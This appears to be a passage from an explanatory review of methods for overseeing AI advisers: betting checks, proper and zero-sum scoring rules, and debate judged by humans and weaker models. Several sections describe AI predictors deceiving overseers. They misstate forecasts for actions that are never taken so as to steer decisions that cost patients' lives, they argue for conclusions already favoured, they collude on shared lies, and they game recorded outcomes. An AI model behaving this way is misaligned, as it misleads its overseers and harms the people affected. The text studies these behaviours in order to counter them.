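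More recent models seem to report more of what guides them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked nine models to respond to each case in 16 ways, including stating a probability, making a decision and accepting or refusing a bet. The cases covered screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden identities and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, one inferred number per case predicted most of the responses well. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the other responses combined.

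An overseer can use betting questions to check whether a system acts on its own estimates. If a system estimates that a patient has a 40% risk of death without a drug, it should, in a fresh session, accept a bet that wins two points if a similar untreated patient dies and loses one point otherwise. The bet is favourable at any probability above one in three. If the system refuses, either it does not act on the 40% estimate or it treats bets differently from other decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to take an equivalent action, but the strongest model mostly did not.

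These results are encouraging for estimates that a system has no reason to distort, but they are weaker evidence about a system defending itself, because none of the experiments rewarded a model for misreporting. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated system could deceive an overseer and still pass their tests. The first test also requires true outcomes, so an overseer checking a claim about withholding the drug would have to use past patients who went without it.

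Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it represents a statement as true or false. Yamin and colleagues note that many such methods need labelled examples, which add outside information and make it harder to interpret the result as the model's own belief. Labels for individual counterfactuals would be especially hard to get because, for example, nobody knows which patients a drug saved.

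### What behaviour can reveal about perceived harm

Suppose the hospital's system claims that it recommended the drug because it believed the drug would harm nobody. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer could learn about such a belief from what a system does and what follows. The paper starts with generous assumptions. It assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever gives the best expected outcome in that model. It also assumes that the observer can measure the outcome the system is trying to improve.

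The remaining assumption, called grounding, is that the system's model correctly predicts the results of every available decision in the setting where people have observed the system. A system that misjudged the drug because of hidden frailty would not be grounded. Grounding therefore takes the accuracy of the system's average estimates as given, leaving only the question of what the system believes about harm.

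Bellot and colleagues define the counterfactual harm gap of a decision d, compared with a baseline d₀ in circumstances c, as

Ω(d, d₀, c) = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)} | c]

where Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. This is the earlier measure of expected harm, except that the average uses the system's own model. Ω is therefore the share of people whom the system believes its decision harms.

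Grounding means that the system's model contains the same survival rates as the world, μ₁ with the drug and μ₀ without it. Its perceived harm therefore has the same limits that a perfect trial puts on the true fraction harmed, from max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) to min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). The paper gives a different range, from max(0, μ₀ + μ₁ − 1) to min(μ₀, μ₁), which appears to be a mistake because it limits the fraction of people who would survive with or without the drug. If everyone survived either way, the printed formula would put the harm at 100%.

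With survival of 65% on the drug and 60% without it, the system could believe that the drug harms anywhere from 0% to 35% of patients. It would recommend the drug either way, because only the average outcome affects its choice, so watching more recommendations would not narrow the range. The limits are more useful when an action nearly always turns out well. If 99% of patients survive with the drug, a grounded system can't believe that the drug harms more than 1%.

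If a system's goal includes an aversion to harm, its choices might depend on how many people it thinks the drug would kill. An observer could then infer something about that belief from the system's choices, but would first have to know how strong the aversion was.

Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what a system believes about unfamiliar circumstances. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the hospital then considers using it for patients whose blood pressure another drug has already improved. Two possible internal models fit all the observations but make different predictions for these patients.

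| | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The system would choose treatment 1 for the new patients under one model and treatment 0 under the other. Observing the system in more environments can rule out some models. But if it pursues a goal whose relation to the measured outcome is unknown, its observed behaviour is compatible with any preference in the new setting.

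Bellot and colleagues support their assumption that a system has a causal model by citing a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt. It shows that, under idealised conditions, an agent able to perform well across enough different environments must have learned a causal model of them. This makes it reasonable to ask what a highly capable system predicts would happen if it took a different action.

But the result doesn't show that any particular AI system meets its conditions, or that what a system tells an overseer comes from the model that guides its actions. An agent can also choose well without knowing what would have happened to each person. If it knew only average effects, it could make the best choices for survival without learning that drug B kills some patients and drug A kills none.

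### Recording estimates before the action

A system's written argument for an estimate may not show how the system reached it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that training can lead a model to argue for a conclusion it already favours, and that a weak reviewer may be persuaded. The overseer should therefore have the estimates recorded before the system acts, and have someone who has not read the argument check them.

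The timing of an estimate matters because the reasoning a model has just written affects the number it gives. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An estimate that a system gives after defending its action may therefore partly reflect the defence.

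Asking for a number with no reasoning could make the estimate worse. In the study of 40 policies, asking models to think step by step raised accuracy on the questions about direction from 72% to 93%. A sensible compromise is to let the system reason about each option in separate sessions, before it has chosen an action to defend. The overseer should keep the estimates from every session so nobody can later select the most convenient one.

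The record should state the baseline, the outcome, the group and the time limit, with a probability for each option and a range of uncertainty. It should be stored where neither the system nor its developer can alter it. For a software agent that acts within seconds, a program could require this record before allowing certain commands, such as deleting files or blocking a payment.

The reviewer should see the facts of the case and the two options, and estimate the harm before seeing the system's estimate. The system's argument is worth reading after that, because it may mention something the reviewer missed. If the reviewer then changes the estimate, the overseer should ask which fact caused the change and check it. For example, a hospital can verify "the patient had a severe allergy", but "the situation was deteriorating rapidly" may only repeat the system's conclusion.

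Recording a system's estimate of the avoided harm early prevents the system from raising it after seeing the result. A system that expects to need a justification can still exaggerate at the start, but the record gives the overseer a forecast for the chosen action to check against later events.

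## Scoring predictions when only one action is taken

Recording a system's forecast gives it a reason to be accurate only if accuracy has consequences for the system. An overseer can pay a human adviser according to a score for accuracy, and a developer can use the same score as a reward when training an AI system. This works well for predictions of what will happen, but much less well when an adviser predicts the results of several possible actions, because the overseer takes only one of them and can score only that prediction.

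### Rewards for honest forecasts

Some obvious ways of rewarding forecasts encourage exaggeration. Suppose an adviser believes that a patient has a 35% risk of death, and its score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. An honest forecast would score 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545 on average, while a forecast of no risk would average 0.65.

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring predictions under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. If the adviser believes the probabilities q and reports p, the expected score is

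S(p, q) = Σ q(ω) S(p, ω),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes ω. The rule is proper if reporting p = q gives the highest value, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. The difference matters because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, paying an adviser $5 whatever happens is proper but gives no reason to be accurate.

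The logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. For the patient with a 35% risk, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.65, compared with −0.71 for a forecast of 20% and −0.69 for one of 50%.

### The forecast that nobody tests

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that scoring rules that normally reward honest forecasts can fail to do so when the forecast guides a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses their example. An adviser knows that one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision-maker asks for a forecast of each, takes the action with the better forecast, and applies the logarithmic score to that forecast alone.

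If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the adviser instead says that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the worse one. The adviser's forecast for that action was honest, and its expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie pays because the worse action usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict. Nobody ever tests the false 20%.

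The same could happen with the hospital's severe patients. If severity is the only confounder, 60% of them die with the drug and 70% without it. An honest adviser would expect to score −0.67 for each patient. The adviser could claim that 75% die with the drug so that the hospital withholds it, which would raise the expected score to −0.61. Ten more patients in every hundred would die, and the death rate in the hospital's records would match the adviser's forecast of 70% without the drug.

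Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this in general when there is a single adviser and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each one is. Any remedy therefore has to use an asymmetric rule, consult more than one adviser, or have the decision-maker sometimes take an action that doesn't look best.

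An AI system trained only to predict past events has no direct incentive to steer decisions, because its forecasts cannot change what already happened. Hudson describes several ways such a system could still come to steer them. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a developer might keep whichever versions score best when used.

### Taking every action sometimes

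Chen and colleagues give up always taking the best-looking action. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. This is the same correction as an importance weight. If R(a) is the probability of taking action a, that action contributes

R(a) × S(p_a, q_a) / R(a) = S(p_a, q_a)

to the expected score, where p_a and q_a are the adviser's report and belief about that action. The probability cancels, so the adviser cannot gain by changing it, and the adviser does best by being honest about every action.

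Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has a chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the ones less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. If the hospital withheld the drug from a random 5% of severe patients, it would expect one extra death for every 200 severe patients. If it withheld the drug from a smaller share, it would have to multiply the scores from those cases by a larger number. The multiplier is 20 at 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so a few cases would dominate the adviser's total. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at all.

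With several advisers, this requirement is unavoidable. If the decision-maker never takes some action, two advisers who disagree only about that action have the same expected score for any given report, so the score cannot give both an incentive to be honest. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the general formula for such scores. Under this formula, the score for an action with zero probability can be almost anything, since nobody will receive it.

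### Paying for good results

Another remedy is to give up symmetry and pay the adviser more when the outcome is better. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a scheme in which the adviser recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision-maker follows the recommendation, then pays the adviser according to the prediction and the result.

Suppose the adviser predicts that a patient will survive with probability p. The hospital awards 2p − p² points if the patient survives and −p² if the patient dies. If the true probability is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q and then equals q². If severe patients survive with probability 0.4 on the drug and 0.3 without it, an honest adviser's expected score is 0.16 for recommending the drug and 0.09 for recommending against it. The adviser does best by recommending the better treatment and predicting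 its result honestly, and the hospital doesn't have to randomise.

However, somebody has to decide how good each outcome is. That is easy if only survival matters, but harder if the hospital also cares about disability, pain and cost. Hudson warns that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or how honestly they can report it. A system rewarded for recorded survival would also gain from an action that led staff to miss deaths after discharge.

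The payment gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action, but it does not test any estimate of how much worse the alternative would have been. This is a more basic limitation for an overseer checking a claim about avoided harm. A hospital could have reason to trust the recommendation to use the drug but not the claim that the drug saves ten lives in every hundred.

### Advisers who care about the decision

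The schemes above assume that advisers care only about their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers advisers who also care which action the decision-maker takes. In its example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before choosing a park or a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

Suppose the kickback is $200. The mayor can pay the forecaster using a proper scoring rule and deduct $200 whenever she books the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's only concern is accuracy. But the forecaster might then refuse to take part, so the mayor can add a fixed payment, which may have to be as large as the most the forecaster could gain from influencing her.

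The mayor also needs to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier proves that if she knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or $100 for a $50 range. She can halve this limit by consistently using the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. An overseer might estimate what a developer would earn from approval, but estimating what an AI system would gain from getting its preferred action approved is much harder.

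Boutilier's method does not solve the problem of the untested forecast, because it assumes that the decision-maker observes the predicted event whatever they decide. The mayor can see whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony, but the hospital cannot see whether a treated patient would have died without the drug.

### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson keeps a symmetric rule and lets the decision-maker always take the best-looking action, but uses at least two predictors. Both forecast the results of every action. The decision-maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either of them, even if the other disagrees. After seeing the outcome ω of that action, a, the decision-maker gives predictor 1 the score

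s(p₁ₐ, ω) − s(p₂ₐ, ω),

where s is a strictly proper scoring rule and p₁ₐ and p₂ₐ are the two forecasts for the action. Predictor 2 gets the same number with the opposite sign, so the scores always add up to zero.

The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example, using the logarithmic score. Forecasts not mentioned are honest.

| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Action taken | Expected scores |
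|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Better | 0 and 0 |
| Gives the better action 20% | Honest | Better | −0.22 and +0.22 |
| Gives the better action 20% | Gives the better action 20% | Worse | 0 and 0 |
| Gives the worse action 60% | Honest | Worse | −0.25 and +0.25 |

An easily predictable action no longer gives either predictor an advantage, because the other can predict it just as easily. If only one predictor understates how good the better action is, the decision-maker still takes that action because of the honest forecast, and the dishonest predictor loses points. If both understate it, the decision-maker takes the worse action, but both predictors score zero, and either could gain 0.22 by forecasting honestly. If one predictor overstates how good the worse action is, the decision-maker takes it, and that predictor loses to the honest one.

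Hudson proves that this holds generally when the predictors know the true probabilities. A set of reports is an equilibrium if neither predictor can do better by changing its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and both predictors give honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if the scores are zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

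The actions must be specific enough to forecast. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, and the forecast may then influence the professor's choice of dish. A forecast for "withhold the drug" has the same weakness if it also affects the patient's other care. More detailed descriptions create many more actions to compare, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly eliminate half of them, so 1,000 possible actions take about ten comparisons.

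### Honesty about the action not taken

Hudson's result is more useful for choosing between actions than for estimating avoided harm. The predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen action, but only a weak incentive to be honest about the others. Lying about those wouldn't improve their scores, but it might not lower them either.

For the severe patients, both predictors could give the correct death rate with the drug (60%) but a false one without it (79%). The hospital would give the drug, and both predictors would score zero. The estimated benefit would be 19 lives per hundred patients instead of ten, and a consistency check might not catch the error.

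The predictors could not sustain a much larger lie. If one said that 95% of untreated patients die, the other could say that slightly fewer than 60% do. The hospital would then withhold the drug, 70% of patients would die, and the second predictor would win because its forecast was closer. With the logarithmic score, this threat still lets the predictors give any figure between 60% and about 79%, so the estimated benefit could be anywhere from zero to nearly twice its true size.

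Hudson offers two ways to make predictors honest about more actions. One is to take any action on which their forecasts differ. In theory this makes every forecast honest, but a tiny accidental difference could lead the decision-maker to take a terrible action. The other is to choose randomly among actions the decision-maker would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities. This is safer than randomising over all actions, which Chen and colleagues require, because the decision-maker can exclude catastrophic ones. But the overseer then gets no strict guarantee of honesty about the catastrophes a system says it prevented.

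The proofs also assume that both predictors know the same things. Suppose both know that 50% of patients survive with treatment X. With treatment Y, 45% survive, but predictor 2 mistakenly believes that only 10% do. If predictor 1 is honest, the hospital chooses X and both score zero. If predictor 1 falsely claims that 51% survive with Y, the hospital chooses Y, and predictor 1 gains about 0.40 because 51% is much closer than 10% to the true rate of 45%.

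Chen and colleagues describe a similar temptation in a market where each adviser earns points for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar power a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind power a two-fifths chance. An adviser knows that solar's chance is really one third. If it reports this, the company chooses wind and the adviser earns nothing, because the forecast for wind was already correct. If it also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the adviser earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

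Using two copies of the same model makes shared knowledge more likely, but it also makes collusion a greater concern. Predictors that only maximize their own scores gain nothing by colluding, since one's gain is the other's loss. But if both had another reason to get a particular action approved, they could give the same false prediction and each score zero. Models from different developers may be less likely to share such a preference, though they are also less likely to have the same knowledge.

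Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose actions that looked good in the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded the predictors during training for influencing the choice.

With ordinary scores, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy rose across all actions and the decision-maker did better. In models that had already learned to manipulate the choice, zero-sum training removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training that only stopped rewarding it, provided the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

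These results show that the incentive can work in training even when the forecasts are not identical. But the differences came from randomly switching off parts of one network, so the results don't show what would happen if one predictor had important information that the other lacked.

### Which outcomes to mention

An honest forecast can still mislead if it omits an important distinction. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace an old software system.

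| Outcome | Value to the manager | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The expected value calculated from all four outcomes is 7.6 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one, so the manager should keep the old one. Now suppose an adviser accurately reports that the old system fails 30% of the time and the new one 25%, but reports nothing else. A manager who assumes that the two kinds of failure are equally likely, and that the two kinds of success are too, would value the old system at 7.4 and the new one at 7.75. The manager would then install the new system, which has four times the old one's risk of a major failure.

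The adviser could safely combine the two kinds of success but has to keep the two kinds of failure separate. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to provide the simplest list of outcomes that contains everything relevant. When no detail would change the decision, the rule has to reward the adviser most for giving none. But the adviser can then also give none when details matter, and the decision-maker cannot tell the two cases apart.

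One solution is to ask for a second opinion. One adviser proposes a list of outcomes, and a second may split any of them into finer ones. S₁ and S₂ are the simplicity of the original and revised lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first adviser scores 2S₁ − S₂, minus four points if the extra detail changes the decision. The second adviser scores the negative of that total.

Suppose a list of one outcome scores 1, a list of two scores 2/3, a list of three scores 1/3 and a list of four scores 0. If the first adviser lists only success and failure, the second can split failure into minor and major and change the manager's decision. The first adviser then earns 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 − 4 = −3, where the 4 is the penalty for the changed decision. If the first adviser lists success, minor failure and major failure, no further detail changes the decision. The second adviser then does best by repeating the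 list, and the first earns 2 × 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In equilibrium, the first adviser gives the simplest list for which no extra detail would change the decision.

A similar procedure could expose an omission in a claim about avoided harm, as when a hospital system counts survival but ignores severe brain damage. It works only if both advisers know about the omitted outcome and the decision-maker understands why it matters once someone mentions it. Hudson and colleagues also show how to combine the procedure with zero-sum scores for the forecasts, but advisers still have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that aren't taken.

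Experiments tested the idea on short programming problems. A model saw two proposed solutions and suggested tests to help a judge decide which was better. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 suggested the tests and Claude Sonnet 5 judged from them without seeing the code. When simply asked for tests, Opus gave nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to just under two but made the judge less accurate. Asking Opus to act as if it were being scored by the second-opinion method, or by a related method that allows a rebuttal, led to more accurate judgements with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. Opus wrote only the opening list of tests, and no other adviser challenged it.

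Hudson and colleagues also used the scores to train eight open models. Six learned to suggest fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy stayed roughly the same for most. The smallest model suggested more tests, probably because the task was too hard for it. The experiments are good evidence that the method can help models select relevant information, but weaker evidence about counterfactual claims, because a computer can run both programs, while the hospital can observe only one treatment for each patient.

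### Debate before a weaker judge

The second-opinion method lets advisers add detail but not argue. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge will recognise flaws they could not find alone once an opponent points them out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 human judges and several AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

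People who judged alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Hearing an opposing argument therefore seems to have helped. But guessing would give 50%, so even after the debate these judges were too unreliable to settle an important dispute. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

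Debate affected the AI judges' accuracy differently. When the researchers did not instruct them to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that change. The study therefore shows that adding a debate can make an AI judge less accurate. It does not show that people make better judges, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more accurate before the debate than the human judges were after it.

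Discussion among AI judges didn't reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in, including when they were right. When panels of seven judges drawn from five different models discussed their answers without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. An overseer who uses a panel should therefore probably choose judges from different models and not require them to agree.

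The claims in these debates had known answers, which the debaters could support with facts. None concerned the consequences of an action that nobody took. In a dispute over the hospital's drug, a debater could point out that nobody recorded frailty or that the baseline was missing, and the judge could check both. But if the records fit both a useful drug and a useless one, neither debater can show whether the drug works, and the judge may choose the more persuasive argument.

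Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped more when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. That setup is closer to the position of an overseer whose AI advisers have read thousands of pages of logs, which suggests requiring debaters to quote records that the judge can verify. Researchers could directly test debate about predicted consequences by having models argue about the results of finished but unpublished randomised experiments. The judges would estimate the effect before and after the debate, and researchers would later compare both estimates with the published results to see whether the debate had made the judges more accurate.
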